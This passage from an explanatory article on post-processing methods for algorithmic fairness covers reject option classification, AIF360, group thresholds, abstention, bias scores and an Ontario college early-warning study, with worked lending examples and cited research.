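When θ reaches 0.55, the gap jumps from 20 points in A's favour to 20 points in B's, because both uncertain scores enter the region together. With continuous scores the gap would change gradually, and some θ would close it. But the rule doesn't guarantee equality, and an institution that picks θ by intuition can easily overshoot. The online textbook page *Post-processing Algorithms* gives an example with ten people and θ = 0.7, in which approvals rise from one in four to three in four among noncitizens and fall from six in six to four in six among citizens. The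 noncitizens end up slightly ahead, and correct decisions fall from nine to seven.

### The AIF360 version

AIF360, an open-source Python toolkit for measuring and reducing unfairness, removes the restriction to a region centred on one half. Its version has a cut-off c, which is the centre of the critical region, and a margin m, which is half the region's width. The thresholds are then c − m for the disadvantaged group and c + m for the other. (The code calls the second setting `ROC_margin`, which has nothing to do with the ROC curve.)

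With a cut-off of 0.45 and a margin of 0.02, the example lender's critical region contains only the score 0.45. The lender approves applicants in B with that score and refuses those in A, so both groups have an approval rate of 80% and accuracy is 71.25%. This is the same rule as keeping A's threshold at 0.5 and lowering B's to 0.4.

AIF360's two settings, the cut-off and the margin, can reproduce any pair of group thresholds in which the disadvantaged group's is lower. The cut-off is halfway between the two thresholds, and the margin is half the distance between them. The method cannot set a higher threshold for the disadvantaged group, which predictive parity can require, or apply any rule that needs random decisions. Two people with the same score and group always get the same decision. Some institutions will prefer this to ThresholdOptimizer's random decisions, but it usually makes exact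 equalised odds impossible.

By default, AIF360 tries 100 cut-offs between 0.01 and 0.99 and 50 margins for each, or 5,000 combinations. The user chooses one of three measures to control: the difference in approval rates, in true positive rates, or in "average odds". The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. Among the combinations that keep the chosen measure within 5 percentage points of zero, the tool selects the one with the highest balanced accuracy.

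For the example lender, approving 60% of each group gives a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 65.0% for approving 80% of each. Under that objective, the search would put the cut-off near 0.55, which would take loans away from 200 applicants in A and give no additional loans to B.

If no combination meets the limits, the source code issues a warning and keeps the combination with the lowest value of the fairness measure. Negative values mean that the disadvantaged group is doing worse, so this is the combination least favourable to that group. This should rarely happen with the default limits, because a very high cut-off refuses almost everyone and leaves little gap between the groups, but users who set their own limits should watch for the warning.

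The search also needs past outcomes to calculate balanced accuracy, even when the user wants only equal approval rates. A second version of the tool lets the user set the cut-off and margin directly. According to AIF360, it accepts exactly two groups, so an institution with several racial groups has to combine them or choose which two to compare.

Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), who propose a way to document fairness methods in *BiMi Sheets*, found no statement in AIF360's documentation about whether this method guarantees fairness. AIF360's demonstration, *demo reject option classification.ipynb*, suggests that it doesn't. The demonstration aims for a gap in approval rates of no more than 5 points, choosing the settings on one set of cases and testing them on another.

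| Data and groups | Balanced accuracy, before / after | Gap where settings were chosen | Gap on new cases, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 74.2% / 59.7% | −4.4 | −35.8 / −3.4 |
| Adult (income), race | 74.2% / 62.0% | −0.1 | −22.8 / +0.1 |
| German credit, age | 65.2% / 63.2% | −3.3 | −32.3 / −10.4 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.7% / 65.1% | −4.7 | −24.9 / +5.8 |

A negative gap means the disadvantaged group has the lower approval rate. All four rules met the limit on the cases used to choose them, but two exceeded it on new cases, one in each direction. The drop in balanced accuracy ranged from about 2 points on the German data to more than 14 for sex on Adult, where the tool set the threshold at 0.32 for women and 0.69 for men.

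### The early experiments

Kamiran and colleagues, who developed the method, reported a much smaller loss of accuracy. They used several public datasets, including Adult, where the task is to predict high income from census records, and Communities and Crime, which covers 1,994 communities in the United States. The gap in favourable outcomes was 19.45 points between men and women in Adult, and 43.14 points between groups defined by race in Communities and Crime.

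They trained ordinary models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, and then raised θ from 0.5 to a maximum usually around 0.9. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which means training on nine-tenths of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating until every case has been used for testing. The gap in approval rates fell fairly smoothly as θ rose, and reached about zero near the maximum. Accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 86.5% on Adult and between 74% and 84% on Communities and Crime, so closing the gap lowered it by at most 5 points on the first and 10 on the second.

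They also compared their methods with earlier ones at a gap of 5 points. On Communities and Crime, the best of their methods reached an accuracy of 77%, against 67% for the best earlier method. On Adult, the accuracies were 84.8% and 84.5%. These figures showed that reject option classification was a serious competitor to the methods of its time, most of which required changes to the data or the training. They are little evidence of how it compares with later methods.

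Accuracy is also a doubtful measure here because the test data contained the same supposedly biased decisions as the training data, so correcting a biased refusal would count as a mistake. To avoid this problem, Kamiran and colleagues trained a model on the 1971 Dutch census, in which the gap between men and women in economic status was 58.66 points, and tested it on the 2001 census, in which the gap was less than half as large. This time, accuracy rose with θ until the gap in the model's predictions had fallen to about 20 points, and then declined.

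This fits their view that the usual tests exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by making a model fairer. But women's position in the Dutch economy changed a great deal in thirty years, and a model trained on 1971 data would have underestimated women in 2001 even if every record had been accurate. The experiment therefore shows that the method can help when an outdated model disadvantages one group, but not that the 1971 records were biased against women of equal merit.

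Kamiran and colleagues also tested two variants. One, from the 2012 paper, uses several models and treats a case as uncertain when they disagree. In those cases, people in the disadvantaged group get the favourable decision and people in the other group get the unfavourable one. The models don't need to produce probabilities, but the institution has less control over how many decisions change. On the Communities and Crime dataset, a pair of models that disagreed about 36.55% of cases removed the gap, so group membership alone settled more than a third of the decisions.

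The other variant, introduced in 2018, borrows from situation testing, a procedure courts use to look for discrimination by comparing similar people from different groups. A woman in the critical region gets the decision that the majority of the men most similar to her received. This changes fewer decisions and gives the institution a reason for each one, and it performed about as well as the basic method in the experiments. Unlike the basic method, though, it requires the full details of each application.

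### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The name "reject option" comes from abstention, in which a model leaves uncertain cases to a person. C. K. Chow analysed the idea in 1970. Reject option classification borrows Chow's way of finding uncertain cases, but it rejects only the model's answer and substitutes another without human review.

Abstention gives uncertain cases individual attention, but it can widen some gaps in error rates among the remaining automatic decisions. If the example lender abstained on scores of 0.45 and 0.55, it would refer 30% of A and 40% of B to a loan officer. Among the applicants who still got an automatic decision, the gap in true positive rates would fall from 13.6 points to 7.3, but the gap in false positive rates would grow from 19.8 to 22.2. Uncertain cases are unevenly spread across groups and outcomes, so removing them can raise or lower each error rate.

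Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, found a clearer case of harm. They trained models to predict income from United States census data and let each model abstain on the 20% of cases where it was least confident. With a random forest, accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 78% to 83%. But the share of high earners wrongly classed as low earners fell for white men and rose for the other groups. The largest gap in this share, between white men and black women, reached 40 percentage points, which was wider than when the model decided every case.

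Abstention also affects the people whom the system refers. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine a hypothetical lender in the United Kingdom. Applicants from groups with little or poor-quality credit data are more likely to get uncertain scores and be referred to a loan officer, so they wait longer and depend more on which officer they get. The officer can't predict the future any better than the model can. Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer every prediction and add a warning when it is uncertain. Their argument is mainly legal, and they say this approach's effect on the quality of decisions is unknown.

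A score near one half can come from thin evidence or from plentiful evidence that is evenly divided, and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) separates the two cases. If 100 people are identical in every recorded respect and 50 of them have the outcome, data on more people like them won't make the prediction any clearer. Thin evidence is more common for minorities. In the Adult dataset, 37% of non-white people belong to sets of 25 or fewer people with identical records, compared with 9% of white people. A system that abstains whenever confidence is low will therefore tend to abstain more often on minorities.

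O'Neill and Costello instead use evidence from broader groups to decide cases with little data, and abstain only when the data rule out both possible answers. Reject option classification treats evenly divided cases and cases with little data alike. It would approve all 100 people in the evenly divided set if they belonged to the disadvantaged group and refuse all 100 if they didn't. It would apply the same rule to someone whose score was near one half only because the model had seen few similar people.

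### Abstaining without widening the gap

Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, let an institution fix the share of each group that the system refers and require equal approval rates across groups among everyone else. Their method then finds the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the automatic decisions. It works with an existing model's scores and needs only a sample of scores and group labels, without outcomes. The range of scores that leads to referral can differ between groups.

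Suppose the example lender refers 20% of each group. The best rule refers the 200 applicants in A who score 0.55 and the 200 in B who score 0.45. It approves 600 of the remaining 800 in each group, or 75%. Accuracy on those 1,600 decisions is 76.6%, and no rule that refers 20% of each group could do better, even without a fairness constraint. In Schreuder and Chzhen's experiments, a moderate rate of abstention similarly removed the usual conflict between accuracy and demographic parity.

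However, this only moves the conflict to the loan officer. If the officer approved every referred applicant with a score above 0.5, all 200 from A and none of the 200 from B would get a loan. The lender's final approval rates would be 80% and 60%, the same as under the single threshold.

Learning to defer, an earlier approach that David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, bases the penalty for referring a case on what the reviewer is likely to do. A system trained this way can avoid sending people to a reviewer who tends to misjudge them. The approach requires data on the reviewer's decisions, and Schreuder and Chzhen point out that it gives the institution no direct control over how many cases it refers.

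Lenders and colleagues try to give the reviewer better information. Their system first looks for groups that the model seems to treat badly, such as black women aged 30 to 39 in management. It then compares each person in such a group with the ten most similar white men. If the men did much better, the system marks the prediction as potentially unfair. What happens next depends on the model's confidence:

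| | Confident prediction | Uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of unfairness | Keep it | Refer to a person |
| Sign of unfairness | Refer to a person | Reverse it |

The bottom right cell resembles reject option classification, except that the system reverses a decision only when a comparison with similar people supports the reversal. On the income data, this reduced the largest gap in the rate of missed high earners from 40 points to 20. Accuracy was 80%, 3 points lower than with ordinary abstention but 2 points higher than with no abstention.

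The reviewer also sees the comparison. In one example from Lenders and colleagues, many of the similar men had more education and worked longer hours than the woman, so a reviewer might reasonably keep the prediction of low income. In another, the men matched the woman on both, and a reviewer might overturn it. Lenders and colleagues did not test the system with real reviewers, so the improvement they measured applies only to the cases that no person would see.

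## What data and access do these methods need?

To choose group thresholds, an institution needs past cases that record each person's score and group and, for some criteria, the outcome. It doesn't need the training data, the features (the facts about each person that go into the model) or the model itself. The example lender's table of counts was enough to work out every threshold and error rate, even though the lender has none of the applications behind its scores.

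Any rule based on score and group comes down to a chance of approval for each combination of the two. Let r be that chance, n the number of applicants with the combination, and k the number of them who repay. Then

approval rate = Σ r·n / Σ n

TPR = Σ r·k / Σ k

FPR = Σ r·(n − k) / Σ (n − k)

mistakes = Σ [r·(n − k) + (1 − r)·k]

The first three sums run over the scores within one group, and the last runs over both groups. None of them uses the features or the model's internals, so two different models that produced the same counts would have the same best thresholds. The lender needs only 20 counts, one for each combination of five scores, two groups and two outcomes, and a vendor could supply them without sharing anyone's record.

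Hardt and colleagues call a criterion oblivious if it depends only on the joint distribution of score (or decision), group and outcome, meaning the share of people with each combination of the three. With two groups and a yes-or-no decision and outcome, this distribution consists of eight numbers. Hardt and colleagues assume that the institution knows these numbers exactly, because they are easy to estimate when groups and outcomes are reasonably balanced. The assumption fails when an institution has few cases from one group or no outcomes for the people it refused, which is often the case.

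### Choosing a rule and applying it

The institution needs more than the scores, and what else it needs depends on whether it is choosing a rule or applying it to a new person.

| Method | To choose the rule | To decide each new case |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for demographic parity | Scores, group labels | Score, group label |
| Thresholds for equal opportunity or equalised odds | Scores, group labels, outcomes | Score, group label |
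| Reject option classification, fixed θ | A decision about which group is disadvantaged | Score, group label |
| Reject option classification, θ tuned for equal approval rates | The same decision, scores, group labels | Score, group label |
| Reject option classification, θ tuned for accuracy or error rates | The same decision, scores, group labels, outcomes | Score, group label |
| Bias scores | Scores, features, group labels, outcomes | Score, features |
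| Individual bias detector | Features, group labels, model queries | Features, group label, model queries |
| Counterfactual averaging | Nothing | Features, two model queries |

The last three methods replace one requirement with others, usually the features or the ability to query the model (submit a case and get a score back).

Demographic parity requires the least data. But many pairs of thresholds satisfy it, and the lender can find the most accurate pair only with either outcomes or scores that it trusts as probabilities.

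Calibrated scores can replace outcomes for the other criteria too. If 200 applicants in B have a score of 0.9, the lender can expect 180 of them to repay. By adding up these expected repayments across scores, it can estimate B's true positive rate at 76.8% without recorded outcomes. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) develops estimators of this kind, which use probabilities ("soft labels") in place of outcomes. But the lender needs some outcomes to confirm that its scores are calibrated. If B's applicants with a score of 0.45 repaid 60% of the time, B's true positive rate would be 72.9%, but the lender would still calculate 76.8% from the scores.

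Reject option classification with a fixed θ needs no past cases at all, only a decision about which group is disadvantaged.

All the threshold methods and every version of reject option classification need each new applicant's group label. This is often the hardest requirement to meet, because some institutions never ask for the label and the law may limit whether they can collect or use it.

### Why the sample should be held out

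The past cases should form a held-out sample, meaning that none of them were used to train the model. A model is fitted to the outcomes of its training cases, so its scores separate repayers from defaulters better among those cases than among new applicants. In the extreme case, a model that had memorised its training data would score every past repayer near 1 and every past defaulter near 0. Both of the groups being compared would then seem to have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, and the lender would see no gap to correct.

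An institution needs a further sample to test the rule. If it compares thousands of possible rules on the same cases, some will look fair by luck and fail on new cases, as two of the four rules in AIF360's demonstration did. The Ontario college study used about half of its records to train the model, a quarter to configure the fairness methods and a quarter to test them.

### How large the sample must be

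If an institution measures a rate p on n people, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true positive rate of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.057 with 50 repayers and 0.006 with 5,000, which gives 95% margins of about 11 percentage points and 1 percentage point. The precision of the gap between two groups depends mainly on the number of repayers in the smaller group. If a lender has 5,000 repayers from group A and 50 from group B, the standard error of the gap is still about 0.057.

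The lender would need 1,600 repayers to reduce the standard error to one percentage point. Equalised odds also requires enough defaulters, who are usually much rarer. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.2 to the same precision requires 1,600 defaulters, so if 5% of borrowers default, the lender needs 32,000 loans in each group.

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, account for this uncertainty when choosing thresholds. For equal opportunity, the institution considers only the scores of a group's past repayers as thresholds for that group. If a group has n repayers and the threshold is the kth lowest of their scores, the share of future repayers who fall below it follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, as long as the scores are continuous. The institution can therefore calculate, for each pair of thresholds, the chance that the gap in true positive rates will exceed its tolerance α.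 It keeps the pairs for which this chance is at most δ and picks the one with the lowest estimated error.

For at least one pair to qualify, it is enough for each group to have

log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

repayers, rounded up. With a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, this is 72. With a tolerance of 1 point, it is 368.

An institution will need larger numbers than these in practice. The thresholds that the formula guarantees are the highest score of any past repayer in each group, so the institution would refuse almost everyone. For thresholds that approve about 80% of repayers, a normal approximation suggests that the institution needs roughly 490 repayers in each group to keep the gap within 5 points with 95% confidence. In a simulation with 1,000 cases in total, Li and colleagues found that FairBayes, an earlier method for setting group thresholds, substantially exceeded its tolerance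 on new data.

Another option is a safety margin. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, keep the real gap below α by requiring a smaller gap, α − ε, in the sample, where ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their formula for ε is far too cautious to use directly, since it gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points even with 5,000 repayers in each group, but they say they did not look for the tightest version. Their more useful result is that any method that guarantees a tolerance smaller than the sampling error must lose substantial accuracy on some populations. A lender with 50 repayers in B therefore gains nothing by demanding a gap of less than a point.

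Some groups are too small to support any conclusion. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how high a group's refusal rate must be, given the group's size, to count as statistical evidence of a disparity. For example, if a lender refuses half of all applicants, it will refuse everyone in a group of four by chance one time in 16, which is too often to meet the usual 5% standard.

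The result can also depend on how the institution splits its data into training and test sets. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) identifies a small group in the COMPAS records, defined by more than one characteristic, for which the gap exceeded a fixed fairness limit in about half of the random splits. A test that accounted for the group's size gave the same result in every split.

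### When outcomes exist only for approved applicants

Lenders find out whether someone repays only if they make the loan, and employers learn how well someone performs only after hiring them. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. They don't affect demographic parity, which requires no outcome data, but they can hide a gap in true positive rates. Among people who received a loan, the true positive rate is always 100%, because the lender approved all of them. A gap measured only among approved applicants is therefore always zero, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) point out in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*.

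A lender that uses old loans to choose new thresholds can also get a misleading answer. Suppose the example lender's loan officers used to approve everyone in A who scored at least 0.45 but required at least 0.55 in B. The lender now wants a single threshold of 0.5 and checks it on the loans those officers made. The records are missing 20 repayers from A, all with a score of 0.2, and 130 from B, because the officers refused them.

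| Rule | Cases measured | TPR in A | TPR in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 0.5 | Past loans | 93.1% | 100% |
| Single threshold at 0.5 | All applicants | 90.4% | 76.8% |
| After equalising on past loans | Past loans | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| After equalising on past loans | All applicants | 90.4% | 71.5% |

Judged by the past loans, the new threshold favours B. If the lender leaves A's threshold alone and equalises the rates, it will refuse about 27% of B's applicants with a score of 0.55. The real gap then grows from 13.6 to 18.9 points, which leaves B, the group the officers treated more strictly, worse off.

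In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) prove that, under fairly general conditions, if past decision-makers gave one group more "benefit of the doubt", the other group remains at a disadvantage after an institution equalises true positive rates on the applicants they approved. Giving a group more benefit of the doubt here means reaching further down the list of its creditworthy applicants.

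They illustrated this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, described by their number of bank accounts and record of late payments. For every threshold in the favoured group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher when computed from approved loans alone than from all applicants.

Kallus and Zhou found a similar pattern in New York police records, which cover only people officers had stopped. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and set thresholds so that it would wrongly select 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to resemble the city's population. By that estimate, the rule would select 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white people, 14% of black people, 15% of black Hispanic people and 20% of white Hispanic people.

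A lender that has kept all applications, including those it refused, can also correct the thresholds by reweighting. It estimates each applicant's chance of approval under the old system and weights each observed outcome by the inverse of that chance, so a borrower who had a one-in-four chance of approval counts as four people.

This correction requires the features of everyone who applied, and it assumes that past decisions depended only on information in the records. It also can't account for applicants who had no chance of approval. In the example, the officers approved nobody in B with a score of 0.45, so there are no approved applicants who can be given extra weight to represent that group.

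A lender can instead predict the missing outcomes, but errors in those predictions distort the measured gap. Under the single threshold, the lender refuses 400 applicants in B, of whom 130 would repay. If a model predicted that only 90 of them would repay, B's true positive rate would appear to be 82.7%, and the measured gap would shrink by more than two-fifths. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on the share of each group that the lender refuses and on the prediction error among those refused. An algorithm that minimises the measured gap may exploit these errors without reducing the real gap.

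Their own algorithm limits the possible error and also encourages exploration, in which a lender approves some applicants it would otherwise refuse in order to learn whether they repay. In partly simulated tests, it did about as well as a system that could see every outcome. A real lender would have to accept losses from defaults to get that information.

### Wrong or inferred group labels

An institution without reliable group labels may buy them, or infer them from surnames or other information. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, studied what happens when the labels in the sample contain errors but the institution knows each new person's true group. They proved that the method of Hardt and colleagues will not widen either gap in error rates if two conditions hold:

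- Among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the label are unrelated to the model's prediction.
- For each outcome, the share of wrong labels in one group and the share in the other add up to no more than 1, and neither share is 1.

The second condition is easy to meet, since it allows labels that are wrong 40% of the time in both groups. Random errors make the groups look more alike than they are, so the method corrects in the right direction but too little. If half the labels are wrong, the groups look identical, and the method normally leaves the decisions unchanged.

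Suppose 20% of the example lender's group labels are wrong at random. The gap in true positive rates then appears to be 8.1 points instead of 13.6. To close this apparent gap, the lender keeps the threshold at 0.5 for A and approves 58% of the people labelled B who score 0.45. If it applies that rule using applicants' true groups, the real gap falls to 4.2 points. If it has only the faulty labels when it applies the rule, the real gap falls only to 6.9 points, because some applicants from B miss out on the extra approvals and some from A receive them. Awasthi and colleagues leave this second case to future work.

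The first condition is more likely to fail. It is plausible if the institution infers race from surnames and the model predicts repayment from income, but much less so if both predictions use the same features. Awasthi and colleagues tested such a failure by corrupting labels only for people the model had misclassified. On the Adult income data, even a moderate number of wrong labels made the gaps in error rates much larger. They advise against using the method if the institution expects either condition to fail.

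They also tried inferred labels on survey data about drug use from 1,885 people. One model guessed each person's gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. Another predicted drug use from different features. For amphetamines, the method reduced the two gaps in error rates between genders from 8.5 and 10.6 percentage points to 7.6 and 6.5. The share of wrong predictions rose from 31.7% to 33.9%, compared with 35.2% using true gender labels. For cannabis, one gap grew from 5.2 to 7.3 points, which they attribute to the small sample.

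### Bias scores

Some methods do not use the group label at decision time. *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) replaces it with a second model that uses a person's features to estimate the probability that they belong to each group. The institution then calculates a bias score for every decision and reverses those with scores above a cut-off.

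For demographic parity, with A as the group that has the higher approval rate, the bias score of a person with features x is

± [P(A | x)/P(A) − P(B | x)/P(B)] / (2c − 1)

The sign is plus if the original model recommends approval and minus if it recommends refusal. The probability of the more likely outcome is c. The numerator measures how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap in approval rates. The denominator is the expected loss of accuracy, which is small when the model is uncertain.

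Consider three applicants whom the example lender would refuse under a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | Estimated chance of being in B | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 90% | 16 |
| 0.45 | 60% | 4 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2.7 |

With a cut-off of 5, the lender would approve only the first. An applicant with a score of 0.55 and a 90% chance of being in A also has a bias score of 16, so the lender would refuse that person. Like reject option classification, the method mostly changes uncertain decisions, but it uses the probability of group membership instead of the group label. If the features reveal the group with certainty, the rule becomes an ordinary threshold for each group. Otherwise, the lender treats an applicant from A whose features resemble those of B's applicants like one from B.

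Equal opportunity requires a model that predicts group and outcome together. Equalised odds requires two bias scores for each person and a rule that combines them. In every case, Chen and colleagues choose the rule using a sample with features, outcomes and true group labels. The method therefore suits an institution that has group labels only for past cases but can see the features, not just the scores, of both past and new ones.

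Lacking the group label also reduces accuracy. Hou and Zhang show that when the institution knows each person's group, the adjustment needed for equal opportunity stays within a fixed limit, however small the tolerance α. Without the label, the adjustment grows in proportion to 1/α on some populations as α shrinks. If the features predict group poorly, a strict tolerance can leave the institution's decisions with little predictive value.

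### Querying the model

If an institution can submit altered cases to the model, it can see how much the group label affects each score. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, use this for a method called counterfactual averaging. The institution scores each person twice, once as a member of each group, and takes the average:

new score = ½ [f(x, A) + f(x, B)]

Here f is the original model and x stands for the person's features other than the group label. Someone who would score 0.6 as a member of A and 0.5 as a member of B gets 0.55, whichever group they belong to. The institution doesn't need to know the person's group, and it needs no past cases to set up the method. But the model must take the group label as an input.

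Counterfactual averaging removes only the direct effect of the group label. If income differs between the groups and the model uses income, the scores still reflect that difference. Arévalo and Oliva prove that the new scores are independent of group if the other features are too, but those features rarely are. If the example lender's model doesn't use the group label, the two queries return the same score and averaging changes nothing, so the 20-point gap in approval rates remains.

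The method reduced the gap in approval rates by up to 38% and the average odds difference by up to 45% in tests on the Adult, COMPAS and German credit data with three types of model. Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original. Arévalo and Oliva also propose a formula meant to certify the largest remaining gap in error rates, but institutions cannot rely on it because it gives zero for any model that ignores the group label, even though such models can have large gaps.

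In *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness*, the institution queries the model to find how each person in a sample from the disadvantaged group would have scored as a member of the other group. It marks those whose scores rise the most and trains a second model, the individual bias detector, to recognise similar people from their features. When the detector identifies a new applicant from the disadvantaged group, that person gets the decision they would have received as a member of the other group.

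This requires no outcomes. The detector also saves money when a vendor charges per query, because the institution pays for a second query only for the people the detector identifies. The method still requires knowing who belongs to the disadvantaged group.

An institution that can't query the model can train a surrogate model on its own records and query that instead. The Ontario college study adapted the bias detector in this way, though a surrogate may respond differently from the original model.

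### What the scores cannot reveal

Even perfect data on scores, groups and outcomes can't show why a gap between groups exists. Hardt and colleagues prove this by constructing two situations that produce identical statistics but most people would judge differently. In both, each group makes up half the population. The variable g is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who don't.

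In the first situation, 88% of one group and 12% of the other repay. The lender sees a person's financial activity, x₂, which equals repayment, y, plus random noise, and so is related to group only through repayment. It also sees a feature such as the languages spoken at home, which reveals the person's group, g, but gives no further information about repayment. The most accurate score is x₂ + g, which raises or lowers people's chances because of their group and so looks like profiling. The best score that satisfies equalised odds is x₂ alone, so the correction removes the profiling.

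In the second situation, the chance of repayment depends only on wealth, x₃, and one group is wealthier on average. The most accurate score is x₃, which does not use group directly. To satisfy equalised odds, the lender has to adjust the score by group, using x₃ − g, which lowers the wealthier group's scores and raises the other group's.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that group, outcome, original score and corrected score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only these quantities therefore gives the same result for both, and the same thresholds satisfy equalised odds in both. Access to the features is not enough to tell the situations apart, because the lender could observe financial activity, language and wealth together and still not know which of them affects repayment. The lender would also need evidence from outside the data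 about what the features mean and how they came to differ between the groups.

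## What happens when an institution can see only a vendor's scores?

An institution that buys a predictive model often receives the scores and little else. In *Fairness Theatre*, Kelly McConvey and colleagues investigated what it can do with them, using student records from a public college in Ontario. The college's early warning system predicts whether new students will complete their programmes, so that advisers can contact those who seem unlikely to. They tested six post-processing methods, but none consistently made the system fairer. McConvey and colleagues mainly blame the college's limited access to the model, but their own results suggest that most of the failures came from how they set up the methods.

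### What the college can see

In a typical contract, the vendor decides which features go into the model, what data to train it on and what it should optimise. The college sees the scores and can match them with its own records of each student's age, gender, residency and eventual outcome. It can also decide how low a score must be before an adviser gets in touch. It can't inspect or retrain the model, and McConvey and colleagues assumed that it couldn't submit altered cases either. The real college had slightly more control. Its platform chose and trained models automatically, but staff could add features.

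McConvey and colleagues couldn't run their tests on the working system, so they built a replica. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on the college's data, because the platform had selected models of the same general type. They then treated the replica as a vendor's system. They had no figures on the real system's scores or errors, so they can't say how closely the replica matches it.

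The college supplied 15 years of records. McConvey and colleagues kept the 168,550 records for first-semester students with a known outcome, of which 97,599 were for domestic students and 70,951 for international students. They trained the replica on 84,274 records, used 42,138 to calibrate its scores and configure the fairness methods, and kept the remaining 42,138 for testing. They compared groups by age, gender and residency, adjusting for one attribute at a time.

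### A positive prediction means no help

In this study, "positive" means that the system predicts a student will succeed, which the college defines as completing the programme within the time allowed. Help goes to students with a negative prediction, whereas in lending the benefit goes to people with a positive decision. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. A false negative is a student who would have succeeded anyway but who takes up an adviser's time and may feel stigmatised.

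Before any adjustment for fairness, the replica predicted success for 75.6% of domestic students and 91.6% of international students. Part of this gap reflects a real difference in outcomes, since the published error rates imply that about 66% of domestic students and 84% of international students succeeded. But the replica also wrongly predicted success for a larger share of the international students who were struggling.

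| Method | Predicted to succeed (domestic / international) | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 75.6% / 91.6% | 92.1% / 98.1% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Single adjusted threshold | 79.4% / 91.6% | 94.8% / 98.1% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| Group thresholds with a 50% target | 47.0% / 43.6% | 62.9% / 50.0% | 16.4% / 8.7% |
| Bias scores | 75.6% / 91.2% | 92.1% / 97.8% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
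| Individual bias detector | 75.6% / 95.6% | 92.1% / 99.0% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
| Reject option classification, favouring the smaller group | 71.3% / 92.1% | 88.3% / 98.3% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Reject option classification, favouring the group with the lower positive rate | 79.4% / 88.1% | 94.8% / 95.7% | 49.9% / 46.2% |

The sixth method, decoupled classifiers, fits a separate small model to each group's scores. The scores were already calibrated, so this method changed only 23 predictions for age and none for gender or residency.

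### Too little change, and too much

A method called GetFair searches for a single threshold that balances accuracy against equal positive rates. It lowered the threshold from about 0.50 to between 0.39 and 0.46, which changed only 942 to 1,189 of the 42,138 predictions, depending on the attribute. Accuracy stayed at about 84%. As with the example lender, moving a single threshold did little to close the gaps.

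McConvey and colleagues also tried giving fairness all the weight and accuracy none. A threshold that predicted success for everyone would then have been a perfect solution, but the search again settled close to 0.50. Both the search procedure and the restriction to one threshold therefore seem to have limited the method.

Separate thresholds for each group had a much larger effect. McConvey and colleagues set them so that the system would predict success for 50% of each group, which changed about a third of all predictions. True positive rates fell by 29 to 48 percentage points in the main age, gender and residency groups. The system missed far fewer struggling students, but only because it put about half of all students on the advisers' list. In McConvey and colleagues' example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in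 the first weeks of term, compared with about 35 at the original rate.

This resulted from the target that McConvey and colleagues chose. Before the adjustment, the replica predicted success for about 82% of all students. Group thresholds that gave every group that rate would have achieved demographic parity without making the list longer. With thresholds set by residency, about 1,600 places on the list would have moved from domestic to international students.

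The college can equalize positive rates without exceeding its advising capacity. It's less clear that it should, because it would be moving places from a group in which about a third of students don't succeed to one in which about a sixth don't.

The study also leaves out the most obvious candidate, the method of Hardt and colleagues, even though the college had all the data that method needs.

### When the gaps close and the errors grow

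McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for adjustments that improve the fairness figures on an institution's dashboard while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse. They don't apply it to methods that change almost nothing, since those don't improve the figures either.

The clearest example is their use of bias scores to equalise true positive rates by gender, which made the system look fairer by three measures but miss more struggling students. The gap between women and men in true positive rates shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap in false positive rates from 15.5 points to 10.3. The gap in positive rates also narrowed. However, the false positive rate rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men. The published rates imply that advisers would miss roughly 3,400 more struggling students, while their list would shrink from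 about 7,400 students to 2,600.

This confirms that fairness metrics can converge across groups while errors increase. A college could detect the increase by monitoring each group's error rates as well as the gaps between them.

McConvey and colleagues estimated each student's group from the score alone. The college also has the features that the method normally uses, so limited access doesn't explain the result. Because the group estimate came from the score, every part of the bias score depended only on the student's score, and two students with the same score always got the same decision. The method could only apply one rule to everyone, much as GetFair does.

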